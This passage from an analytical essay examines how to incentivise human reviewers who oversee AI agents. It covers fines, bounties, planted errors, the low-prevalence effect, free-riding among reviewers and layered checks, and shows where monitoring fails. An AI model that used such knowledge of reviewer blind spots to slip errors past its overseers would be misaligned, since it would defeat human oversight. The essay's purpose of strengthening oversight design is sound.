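Yin and colleagues assume in both results that pay can't be negative, so a careless reviewer can at worst earn nothing. Reviewers respond to the difference in pay between right and wrong answers, and a fine increases that difference without costing the employer anything up front. At a 1% error rate, the employer could pay a flat 62.5 cents an item and fine the reviewer $62.50 for each error that gets through. A careful reviewer would pay an average of 12.5 cents an item in fines and keep 50 cents, which just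 covers the cost of reading.

If errors become a hundred times rarer, the flat fee can stay the same, but the fine has to rise to $6,250. The fine is then limited by how much the reviewer can afford to lose or will agree to risk. Dismissal works like a fine. If every missed error is discovered and costs the reviewer the job, a reviewer who would be $20,000 worse off without it has reason to read at any error rate above 1 in 32,000.

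Legal liability is a fine that a court imposes. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models an AI maker and a user whose decisions may harm other people. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly and can afford the damages, making the user fully liable is best. If the user overrates the AI, moving some of the liability to the maker can be better. The user in the model spends effort working out what is at stake, not finding the AI's mistakes, so the result may not apply exactly to reviewers, but overconfidence is a problem for them too. A reviewer who thinks that 0.1% of items are bad when the true figure is 1% would need to face a fine of $625, ten times the amount calculated above, before reading seemed worthwhile.

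An employer could instead pay a bounty for each real error the reviewer catches. Yin and colleagues' results don't cover this bounty because it depends on whether the AI's original output was wrong, not only on whether the final output is right. The bounty has to be as large as the reward or the fine, but the employer rarely has to pay it.

| Scheme | Payment needed if 1% of items are bad | Payment needed if 0.01% are bad | Average cost to the employer per item |
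|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct item | $62.50 | $6,250 | About $62, rising to $6,250 |
| Flat fee, with a fine for each missed error | $62.50 fine | $6,250 fine | $0.50 |
| Bounty for each real error caught | $62.50 | $6,250 | $0.50 |
| Bonus for each planted error caught, with 2% of items planted | $31.25 | $31.25 | $0.50, plus the cost of making the plants |

So the contracting paradox is mainly a problem for employers who pay for final accuracy and can't impose fines. But bounties also have drawbacks. At the lower error rate, a careful reviewer would collect a bounty about every five weeks of full-time reading, and few people would work that long for an uncertain payment. Reviewers would also have a reason to argue that harmless outputs were errors, or even to let an agent make more mistakes.

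### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find. With a small probability ρ, the employer deliberately makes the AI's output on an item wrong. The employer already knows the right answer and pays the reviewer a bonus, b, for correcting the error. Reviewers know how often errors are planted but not in which items, so they have to read everything to catch them, and they catch real errors along the way.

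Reading an item now raises the reviewer's expected pay by ρqb, and the bonus they need is

b = c/(ρq)

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. At a planting rate of 2%, a bonus of $31.25 is enough, and the employer pays 50 cents an item on average. If planted errors are expensive to make, the employer can use fewer and pay a larger bonus for each. At a planting rate of 0.1%, the bonus would be $625.

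The reviewer should also have to say what is wrong with an item. Otherwise, they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

Planting errors makes it easier to keep reviewers attentive, but reviewing still isn't worthwhile if real errors are too rare. If only 1 in 10,000 server changes is bad, the rate is below the company's threshold of 1 in 8,000, so the company should still leave them unread.

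Yin and colleagues tested their scheme, in which an employer pays people to correct an AI's labels, on data from an opinion survey and a study of proteins. It reached the same statistical precision as the methods they compared it with for about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. But the labellers were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the result supports the way the scheme divides a budget and doesn't show whether real reviewers would read more carefully.

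### How rarity affects what people see

Even people who are trying to find errors miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with visual searches, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' artificial baggage-screening task, people missed targets at four times the rate when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. Targets are often much rarer in real searches. For example, breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image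 perception*.

The calculations so far have kept q at 80% while p fell. If q falls as well, the payment problem gets worse. At an error rate of 0.01%, a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 40% would raise the reward per correct item from $6,250 to $12,500.

The tendency to miss rare targets may be partly rational. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects and say "nothing there" sooner when targets are rare, and someone weighing effort against the chance of a find would do the same. People also respond to payment. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rare targets were easier to find when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But a target's frequency affected people more than its reward, so part of the tendency may be outside their control. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due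 to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. A bonus might reduce this drifting but is unlikely to stop it.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting ten bursts of 40 images, in which half the images contained a target, into a set of 1,000 images in which 2% did. During the bursts, people learned after each image whether they had been right. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. In that experiment, they had become readier to say "target" without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects. Two later studies, one of specialists who screen for cervical cancer and one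 of airport baggage screeners, found that bursts also made people better at telling the two apart. However, the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

### Planted targets in the laboratory and at airports

Spreading the planted targets out avoids that problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar shapes, and found that scattering the planted targets worked about as well as showing them in a burst. In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary images, and in one part of the session the researchers mixed in 50 more images that each contained one of the letters. Students found 68.7% of the real targets without the added images and 74.4% with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

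These students received course credit and no bonus for catching targets, so the gain didn't come from the incentive that Yin and colleagues describe. Becker and colleagues think the plants made targets seem more common. Students were more accurate when they were told after each plant whether they had found it, but there was a gain even without this feedback.

A gain of this size may be worth little to a company. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, catching another 5.7% of bad server changes would save $285 per 1,000 changes, and three more false alarms at $100 each would cancel that. Getting someone who approves everything unread to start reading would save $4,000. Planting is most valuable if it can get such people to read, but these experiments tested people who were already looking.

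Chen and Howe compared planting with the practice in Australian breast screening, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In their planted version, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the planted images, because a real clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Participants searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before calling an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

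They found more targets but probably raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe saw no convincing evidence that the participants had become better at telling targets from non-targets. A second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, gave a similar result. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were young adults, not radiologists, but the longer searches suggest that people who know that targets are planted still work harder.

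Airports have used planted errors for years. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was planted. Many countries require airports to use the system, and screeners whose monthly detection rate falls too low have to take further training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data from the system are classified, though, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the benefit is or which settings produce it.

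### What can go wrong with plants

Reviewers may learn to recognise plants. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of projected images, because some contain visual flaws or unlikely scenes that could make the system less effective. Suppose reviewers of server changes can spot half of the plants at a glance and collect those bonuses without reading anything. Only about 1% of the remaining items are plants, so reading an item is worth 25 cents to the reviewer and costs 50 cents. They stop reading, but their scores on the plants still look respectable. An employer could guard against this by building plants from errors the AI has really made, and by occasionally asking reviewers to guess which items were planted.

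Skill at finding planted errors may not help reviewers find other kinds. When every plant in one of Becker and colleagues' experiments contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, and didn't look at more shapes than they did without plants. Chen and Howe describe similar results from Wolfe and colleagues, in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun.

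This is a serious problem for AI oversight, because an employer can plant only the kinds of errors it already knows about. A reviewer who has learned to look for deleted files and exposed passwords may be no better at noticing that an agent misunderstood the request. The bonus would still give the reviewer a reason to open each item, but not to look for errors the employer hadn't thought of.

The experiments also used a far higher share of planted items than the 2% in the example. Between a sixth and a quarter of all images were planted in Becker and colleagues' work, and about two-fifths were in Chen and Howe's. If each planted server change cost $10 to make, planting one item in four would cost $3.33 for every real change. The reviewer's time would add 67 cents, using up the whole $4 that reading a change saves at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Making plants at a 2% rate would cost only about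 20 cents per real change. That rate may be enough to motivate a reviewer, but these studies give no reason to expect it to make rare errors easier to see.

A planted error may also slip into real use. If reviewers are given 1,000 items and 2% contain planted errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors approves four of the 20 planted ones. At a real error rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reviewer catches 0.8 real errors on average. If planted errors are as harmful as real ones, planting them does more harm than the review prevents once more than one in five of the approved ones reaches the live system. If real errors are ten times rarer, that threshold falls to one in fifty.

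Planted errors are safest when they can't do anything even if the reviewer approves them. A projected gun exists only on the screener's display, and the dangerous command that Anthropic showed its 1,053 testers likewise existed only on their screens. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the employer leaves planted items out of the final estimate. A planted code change is harder to contain, because colleagues or other agents may build on it before anyone withdraws it. It should exist only in a copy of the project, and the release system should be unable to release it even if the reviewer approves it.

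### Sending people fewer and weightier items

An employer can also make errors more common in the reviewer's queue by leaving out most of the harmless items. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI showed them a confident prediction. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases to send.

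Sending reviewers only the changes most likely to be bad can reduce the payment problem more than any change to the contract. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, paying reviewers for each correct server change would require a reward of $625 each, or about $625,000 for 1,000 changes, to save $4,000. If the company sends them only the 50 changes that touch passwords, of which 1 in 60 is bad, the reward falls to $37.50 and the total to less than $1,900, while their review saves about $3,300. Even the scheme that suffers most from the contracting paradox then becomes affordable. Reviewers may still overlook errors at a rate of 1 in 60, but they can spend longer on each change when they have 50 to check instead of 1,000.

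Sorting works only if someone can predict where the AI is likely to fail. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task "an incredibly powerful skill". For the same reason, an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others can be easier to oversee than one whose rare failures could happen anywhere. If an agent's confidence doesn't help predict its errors, the company has to sort by something else, such as which files a change touches or how much damage the change could do.

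The company should still add a few of the other 950 changes, chosen at random, to the reviewers' queue, so that somebody would notice if the error rate among those changes rose. Planting errors also costs less when the queue is short. At $10 each, ten planted errors among the 50 password changes would cost $100 and would give reviewers frequent practice on the kind of error the company most wants them to catch.

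## Why more reviewers can mean less checking

An employer who doubts that one reviewer will stay attentive can have a second person read the same items. If each reviewer misses one in ten bad changes and their mistakes are independent, two who both read everything will together miss only one in a hundred. But each now has a reason to read less, because the other may catch the error anyway. Economists call this free-riding, and Downs's voters do it when they leave it to others to become informed.

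### When one catch is enough

Suppose an update has made the server agent much worse, so that 1 change in 18 is bad, and any one of n reviewers can stop a change by objecting. Reading a change costs a reviewer 50 cents, and a reviewer who reads a bad change recognizes it 90% of the time. If a bad change gets through, every reviewer loses $50. For a reviewer working alone, reading a change is worth $2.50 on average (1/18 × 0.9 × $50), five times its cost.

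A reviewer with colleagues prevents a loss only if all the others miss the error. Call m the probability that a given reviewer misses a bad change, either because they never read it or because they read it and noticed nothing. The other n − 1 reviewers all miss it with probability m^(n−1), so reading is worthwhile when

pqL × m^(n−1) > c

If the others hardly ever read, the left side is large and it pays to read. If they always read, it doesn't. Reviewers who all behave alike therefore end up reading just often enough to make the two sides equal, so that none of them minds whether they read or not. Let k be c/(pqL), the cost of a check as a share of what it is worth to a lone reviewer. Then m^(n−1) = k. A bad change gets through only if all n reviewers miss it, which has a probability of

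m^n = k^(n/(n−1))

In the example, k is 0.2.

| Reviewers | Chance that each one reads a change | Average readings per change | Bad changes that get through | If everyone read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 89% | 1.8 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 61% | 1.8 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 37% | 1.8 | 13% | 0.001% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 1.8 | 20% | Close to 0% |

Two reviewers miss fewer bad changes than one, but adding a third undoes most of that gain, and a team of five misses more than one person would. Out of 1,800 changes, 100 are bad, and each bad change that gets through costs the company $5,000, so going from two reviewers to five raises its losses from $20,000 to about $67,000.

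As a team grows beyond two reviewers, the total stays at about 1.8 readings per change, but nobody coordinates who reads which change. In a team of five, several people sometimes read the same change, while one change in ten goes unread.

The formula assumes that reviewers know how many colleagues they have, can't see who has read what, and make mistakes independently. It also doesn't apply when k is so small that reading is worthwhile even if everyone else reads, because then everyone reads.

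Another assumption is that each reviewer bears the full $50, however many reviewers there are. If they split the blame equally, two reviewers miss 16% of bad changes and three miss 46%. Five reviewers don't read at all, because each has only $10 at stake, and for that amount reading would be worth no more than its cost even to someone working alone.

One reviewer could instead read every change while the others read none. The reader has good reason to continue, and a colleague who joined in would gain only 25 cents a change, because the reader already catches 90% of bad changes. The team therefore misses 10% of them, whatever its size. This is better than five people reading at random and takes about half the time, but everybody has to know who the reader is.

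### When the group votes

Some reviewers vote instead, such as a panel deciding whether an AI system is ready for release. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In his theorem, the voters' information is fixed. If they have to work to get it, each will consider how likely they are to be pivotal, meaning that their vote would change the result.

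Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, give the condition for a choice between two equally likely answers. Becoming informed is worthwhile if

(x − ½) × Pr(pivotal) ≥ c/M

where x is the probability that an informed voter is right, c is the cost of the information and M is what a right decision is worth to that voter. An uninformed voter guesses and is right half the time, so x − ½ is the improvement.

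Suppose x is 70%, M is 100 points and information costs 8 points. In a group of three where everyone buys it, a member's two colleagues disagree 42% of the time. The left side is 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084, just above 0.08, so all three buy and the majority is right 78% of the time. In a group of seven, a member's six colleagues split evenly at most 31% of the time, when all of them are guessing. The left side is then at most about 0.06, so nobody buys. The group of seven is right only 50% of the time, though it would be right 87% of the time if everyone bought the information.

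Kaushik Mukhopadhaya applied this reasoning to juries in 2003, disputing an argument by American judges that juries of six are inferior to juries of twelve. When being attentive takes effort and everyone shares the benefit of a right verdict, a larger jury may be wrong more often. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, recalculated the model for jurors who are right 75% of the time if they are attentive, and for whom the effort offsets a tenth of the value of a right verdict. Under Mukhopadhaya's assumption that a jury gains nothing if none of its members is attentive, accuracy was highest with three jurors. If such a jury tosses a coin instead, accuracy falls steadily as the jury grows from one juror to twelve.

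Bag and colleagues also found outcomes in which a few jurors sometimes pay attention and the rest never do. Adding more inattentive jurors then doesn't make the verdict any worse. But the jurors would disagree about how many of them should share the work of paying attention. In the coin-toss version, those who never pay attention get the best verdicts when only one juror does the work, while those who do the work want to share it as widely as possible.

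The voting rule matters as well as the size of the group. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) argues that a good rule must both give members a reason to gather information and combine what they find. The paper shows that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

The reason may be how often a single vote decides the outcome. Suppose seven informed reviewers must all agree to block a release, and good and bad releases are equally common. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, one reviewer's vote is decisive in about 6% of cases, compared with 19% under majority rule. If each is right 95% of the time, it is decisive in 37% of cases under unanimity and 0.2% under majority rule. Compared with majority rule, unanimity therefore gives accurate reviewers more reason to do the work and inaccurate ones less.

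### Many people who each know a little

These results assume that people get either all of the information or none of it. In Martinelli's model of an election, voters choose how much to learn, and how well the majority decides depends on how much effort it takes to learn the first small amount.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to each voter, and the effort needed to be right with probability x is (x − ½)², measured in the same units. As the electorate grows, each voter learns less, but the majority's chance of being right settles at about 74%. If the effort is instead (x − ½)³, so that small improvements on guessing take even less effort, the majority does much better. With 101 voters, each is right 58% of the time and the majority 95%. With 1,001 voters, those figures are 53% and 98%.

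Even so, a single voter in either example would learn enough to be certain of the right answer, whereas with the squared cost, a crowd of any size is wrong a quarter of the time.

The result also fails if even the first bit of information takes real effort to get. A large enough electorate then learns nothing and does no better than chance. A big panel of code reviewers is in this position, because each reviewer usually has to open the change and work out what it is for before learning anything. Martinelli's more hopeful result fits the users of an AI product better, since thousands of them may notice small problems while doing something else.

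### What happened in the laboratory

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the theory on 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each group decided by majority vote whether its jar was red or blue, and each member earned 100 points, worth $1, if the group was right. Before voting, each member could pay to draw one ball from the jar. In most sessions, 70% of the balls matched the jar's colour, and in the rest, all of them did. The students played 25 rounds, with new groups each round.

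| Accuracy of a ball | Group size | Cost in points | Bought a ball (predicted) | Group was right (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 70% (100%) | 69% (78%) |
| 70% | 3 | 8 | 58% (100%) | 65% (78%) |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 27% (0%) | 56% (50%) |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 77% (67%) | 82% (77%) |
| 70% | 7 | 8 | 51% (0%) | 71% (50%) |
| 70% | 13 | 8 | 46% (0%) | 76% (50%) |
| 100% | 3 | 8 | 82% (83%) | 99% (98%) |
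| 100% | 7 | 8 | 56% (45%) | 95% (90%) |

When the balls were unreliable, students in groups of seven and thirteen bought far more information than the theory predicts, and larger groups made better decisions. Students in groups of three bought less than predicted unless the price was very high. When a ball settled the question, students behaved much as the theory predicts. Fewer people bought a ball in the larger groups, and groups of seven were wrong more often than groups of three.

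Some of the excess arises because any purchase counts as too many when the theory predicts that nobody will buy. Some students may also have ignored the rest of the group, because someone deciding alone should pay up to 20 points for a 70% ball. But that can't explain why 27% bought at 25 points, a price that isn't worth paying alone or in a group. Bhattacharya and colleagues favour an explanation that combines random mistakes with a dislike of risk.

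*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* describes another experiment in which people also collected too much information when they had to choose the amount in advance. But when they could gather it step by step, groups using majority rule decided hastily and often wrongly.

The students' readiness to buy is encouraging, but reviewers may be less willing to check, because drawing a ball took only a click and a few cents, and the students had nothing else to do. Free-riding was strongest in the sessions with perfectly reliable balls. Code review may be closer to those sessions, since a reviewer who has seen a colleague approve a change may assume that one careful reading is enough.

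### Two people watching one machine

Experiments with automated equipment come closer to the reviewer's job. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone in a flight simulation with 48 pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events, but it gave no prompt for six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

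Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither having a second person nor adding the word "verify" to each instruction made a significant difference to either number. People told beforehand about these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.6 compared with 3.8 among people with ordinary training. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so some may have been busy rather than free-riding.

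In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues found that people who thought a partner was monitoring the same automation checked it less often. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested whether two people together still checked more than one person alone. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, with 144 opportunities to check the automation's readings against the raw data. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, and people with a partner made 85. At least one member of each pair checked on 125 occasions, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone.

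Cymek and colleagues conclude that free-riding can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their data also fit a smaller loss. If both partners had checked independently and as often as people did alone, they would have covered about 137 of the 144 occasions. The pairs achieved about half the gain this would have brought over one person working alone. With so few participants, a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. However, the pairs were clearly ahead only at the start, because people working alone checked more over time while people with partners checked slightly less.

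*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a follow-up study, also measured missed failures. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together found no more than one person working alone. Participants who were told they would each receive feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did better than individuals.

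People may also relax when their partner is a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) studied people who worked with a robot. According to The Psychologist, these people believed they had taken responsibility for the task but looked for defects less attentively than people working alone.

### When everyone takes the same advice

Reviewers can rely on a shared adviser as well as on one another. Suppose three reviewers vote on a release. Each is right 70% of the time after research that takes 8 points of effort, and each gains 100 points if the group decides correctly. As in the earlier calculation, they all do the research, and the majority is right 78% of the time.

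Now an AI system offers all three a free recommendation that is right 75% of the time. Each reviewer would do better to follow it than to rely on their own research. Once one reviewer follows it, research is worth only about 5.5 points to either of the others, so they stop researching too. Once two follow it, the third can't change the result. The group is now right 75% of the time, even though it has gained a source of information better than any of its members. The reviewers' separate mistakes used to partly cancel out, but now all three vote wrongly whenever the AI is wrong.

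The reviewers are better off this way, because each saves 8 points of effort and loses about 3.4 points from worse decisions. The worse decisions matter more to people outside the group, who bear the consequences of a bad release but save no effort.

The economists Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko analysed a similar problem with proxy advisers, firms that sell shareholders recommendations on how to vote at company meetings. In their model, shareholders can buy the recommendation, do their own research or vote uninformed. If the adviser's information is poor, shareholders rely on its recommendation too much and do too little research. The adviser makes the vote better informed only if its information is accurate enough. In the example, the AI would have to be right more than 78% of the time for following it to be better than relying on the reviewers' own research.

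### Layers that count on each other

A user, an automated check, the developer's safety team and an outside auditor may all review an AI agent's action. But the people responsible for each review can use the others as a reason to check less, so the action may not get four full inspections.

Suppose a developer finds it worthwhile to check commands only if more than 1 in 267 is bad. If an automated check already stops 89% of bad commands, as Anthropic's did in its experiment, the developer's own reading prevents a loss only when that check has failed, so their threshold sensibly rises to 1 in 29. But a stricter automated check raises more false alarms, and the company that builds it may choose a looser one if it assumes that users read whatever gets through. An auditor who later sees that the check ran and the user clicked "approve" may take both as signs that someone reviewed the command.

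Suppose four reviewers oversee an AI system and 1 in 100 of its actions is bad. Each reviewer would catch 80% of the bad actions they inspected, and each loses $5,000 when a bad action gets through. Inspecting an action costs a reviewer 50 cents. The inspection is worth $40 to a reviewer who knows nobody else is checking, but only 32 cents to one who believes the other three all are. If every reviewer believes this, none of them inspects anything and every bad action gets through, even though each chose rationally given that belief.

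If the reviewers in each layer knew how often the other layers checked, they would not make this mistake. By the free-riding formula, each layer would inspect about 96% of actions, and only 0.3% of the bad ones would get through. So free-riding by informed reviewers does little damage here, and the harm comes from assuming that others have looked. Each layer could therefore report what it examined and how many errors it found, instead of only passing the action on. The order of the layers also helps, because reviewers in the last layer before an irreversible action can't leave the work to anyone later.

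### Giving each reviewer something to answer for

The most direct remedy is to judge reviewers by their own verdicts instead of the team's result. If a reviewer loses $50 for every bad change they approve, even when a colleague catches it, reading a change is worth $2.50 to them however many colleagues they have. Two reviewers then read everything and together miss only 1% of bad changes. Over 1,800 changes, they save the company $45,000 compared with a single reviewer, for $900 of extra reading. A second reviewer also makes the penalty easier to apply, because each reviewer's objections show what the other missed.

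This remedy has the best experimental support. Besides the 2018 study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an experiment with 46 participants. Telling some of them that the system would track each person's checking and report it back to them reduced the free-riding. In Gersbach and Hahn's model in *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, committee members also work harder and decide better under transparency, though they generally don't like it. The experiments lasted less than a day, and feedback that never has consequences might lose its effect over months.

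A team that can't track individual reviewers can still make one of them responsible. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a randomized trial at Meta, where code changes often went to a whole group of possible reviewers. Making one randomly chosen member of the group responsible cut review time by 11%, which suggests that people had been waiting for somebody else to start. The trial's result is about speed, though, and faster reviews could be less careful. In the server example, naming one reader in a team of five would lower the share of bad changes that get through from 13% to 10%, with about half as much reading.

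Separate duties also give each reviewer a task that nobody else will do. One could be responsible for checking whether a change exposes passwords or data, and another for checking whether it does what the user asked. If each kind of problem accounts for half of the bad changes, reading is still worth $1.25 to each reviewer, more than twice its cost, and neither can leave it to the other. Reviewers may also find more problems because each has less to look for. In the experiments with pairs, both people had the same monitoring job, so the results don't show how well dividing it would work. A company that tries this also has to decide who is responsible for errors that fit neither category.

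Economists often recommend smaller groups for decisions made by vote. Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, find that the best group has a limited size even if its members can talk to each other. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022), in *Appointed learning for the common good*, combine a small committee of at least three members with payments that depend on the margin of the vote. Well-informed members tend to agree, so the payments can reward them for becoming informed even when nobody can tell who voted for what or whether the decision was right.

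Paying reviewers to agree would be risky in AI oversight, because they could collect the money by approving everything or by all following the same AI recommendation. Gersbach and colleagues assume that such collusion doesn't happen, arguing that it is difficult among anonymous voters. But reviewers who know that most changes are fine wouldn't need to collude, because each could expect the others to approve.

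### The case for larger groups

A company might still want many reviewers, because any one of them may be ill, under pressure from a manager or ignorant of the technology involved. A large group also does well when each member stands to lose a lot. If a bad change cost each reviewer $1,000 instead of $50, k would fall from 0.2 to 0.01.

| Reviewers | Bad changes that get through if each has $50 at stake | If each has $1,000 at stake |
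|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Very many | 20% | 1% |

With the higher stake, three reviewers is the best number, but even a very large team misses only a tenth as many bad changes as one reviewer. In general, a very large group beats a single reviewer if k is smaller than 1 − q, the share of errors that one careful reader misses. So large groups make most sense for errors that are easy to overlook and costly to everyone in the group.

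In the Pittsburgh experiment, larger groups also did better when each person's information was unreliable. At a cost of 8 points, groups of thirteen were right 76% of the time and groups of three only 65%. Cymek and colleagues describe a less encouraging calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan. If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than a single operator, but a large enough crew is less reliable.

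The benefit of extra reviewers depends on their making different mistakes, and neither result suggests that the tenth reviewer is as useful as the second. Ten reviewers who read the same AI-written summary may all miss the same error, just as two similar AI systems can. A company that has already named two people to read each change would probably gain more from a third who knows something they don't, such as how the database works, than from several more with the same training.

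## Relying on others to raise the alarm

A company whose AI agent sends out invoices could read none of them and wait for customers to complain. Customers look at their own bills anyway, so the company gets some checking for free. This is oversight by complaint, in which an overseer waits for affected people or insiders to raise an alarm instead of searching for problems in advance. Like free-riding, it leaves the work to others, but an overcharged customer has a good chance of noticing, whereas a reviewer who relies on a colleague can't be sure the colleague looked.

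### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to oversee federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading agencies' documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it leaves the watching to citizens and interest groups, and helps them by giving them access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court. The paper argues that legislators had chosen fire alarm oversight, and that critics were wrong to accuse them of neglecting their duty because they seldom went looking for problems.

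The argument's premise is that legislators want to win re-election, so they look for credit and avoid blame. Patrolling an agency takes up their time with decisions that nobody minds. When they rely on alarms instead, they hear from voters with grievances, whom they can help, and interest groups spend most of the time and money that watching takes. Legislators can therefore be ignorant of most of what an agency does and still hear about the decisions their voters object to.

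The political scientist Rachel Potter objects that agencies respond to these procedures and can shape them to suit themselves, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. An AI developer that designs its own complaint form can do the same, by asking for details that few users have or putting the form where few will find it.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, add that an alarm can be false. A legislator can check an agency's work directly, ask the agency, or ask an informed outsider. Checking directly takes time, the agency may hide what it knows, and the outsider may misrepresent the facts for their own ends. Legislators therefore need to know something about the outsider's motives, as they would with any source. If legislators can't tell good decisions from bad ones, their power to reward and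 punish is useless, and delegating a decision amounts to giving up control over it.

Relying on alarms also looks like less work to the overseer than it is. If a thousand customers each spend an hour working out what went wrong, and an inspector could have found the problem in ten hours, waiting saves the overseer ten hours but takes a thousand hours of customers' time. To judge whether waiting is rational for the public, we have to count the burden on the people who raise the alarm.

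### The patent office's eighteen hours

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, mainly by searching for similar earlier inventions. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated that they spent an average of 18 hours on each application, spread over two or three years. Many bad patents got through, and when courts ruled on a patent's validity, they found it invalid in 46% of cases.

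Lemley argued that the patent office was nonetheless right not to examine applications much more closely, because most patents never matter to anyone. At most about 2% end up in a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. Lemley guessed that about 5% are litigated or licensed for royalties. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. When a patent does matter, the company accused of infringing it has a strong reason to challenge it, and lawyers and experts may spend thousands of hours examining it.

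Suppose the office doubled examination time to 36 hours. Lemley assumed that applicants' costs would rise by half, partly because their lawyers would have more objections to answer. A new application would cost $30,000 instead of $20,000, and a follow-up application $7,500 instead of $5,000. Even with 10% fewer applications, the yearly total would rise by $1.52 billion, from $4.33 billion to $5.85 billion.

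Companies spent about $2.1 billion a year on patent lawsuits and $524 million on licensing negotiations. If closer examination prevented 10% of patents, and these costs fell in proportion, the saving would be $262 million a year. Doubling examination time would therefore cause a net loss of $1.26 billion a year. Lemley also tried a much more generous assumption, that the extra hours would cut litigation and licensing by 46%, the share of patents that courts reject. The saving rose to $1.21 billion, still less than the cost of the extra hours.

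Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reached the opposite conclusion by replacing several of Lemley's guesses with estimates. They used data on 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017. Because examiners get less time per application when they are promoted, they could compare the same examiner's decisions with more and less time, while controlling for experience. For patent applications on AI, the time allowed falls from 45.1 hours at one of the lowest grades to 23.4 at a senior one.

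Examiners granted more patents after promotion, and the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. Among US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, those granted by senior-grade examiners were about seven percentage points less likely to be approved there than those granted at the lower grade. Applications handled at the senior grade also led to lawsuits 1.78 times as often. Frakes and Wasserman used such differences to estimate the effect of doubling every examiner's time.

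| Yearly effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer patents granted | 10%, assumed | 27%, estimated |
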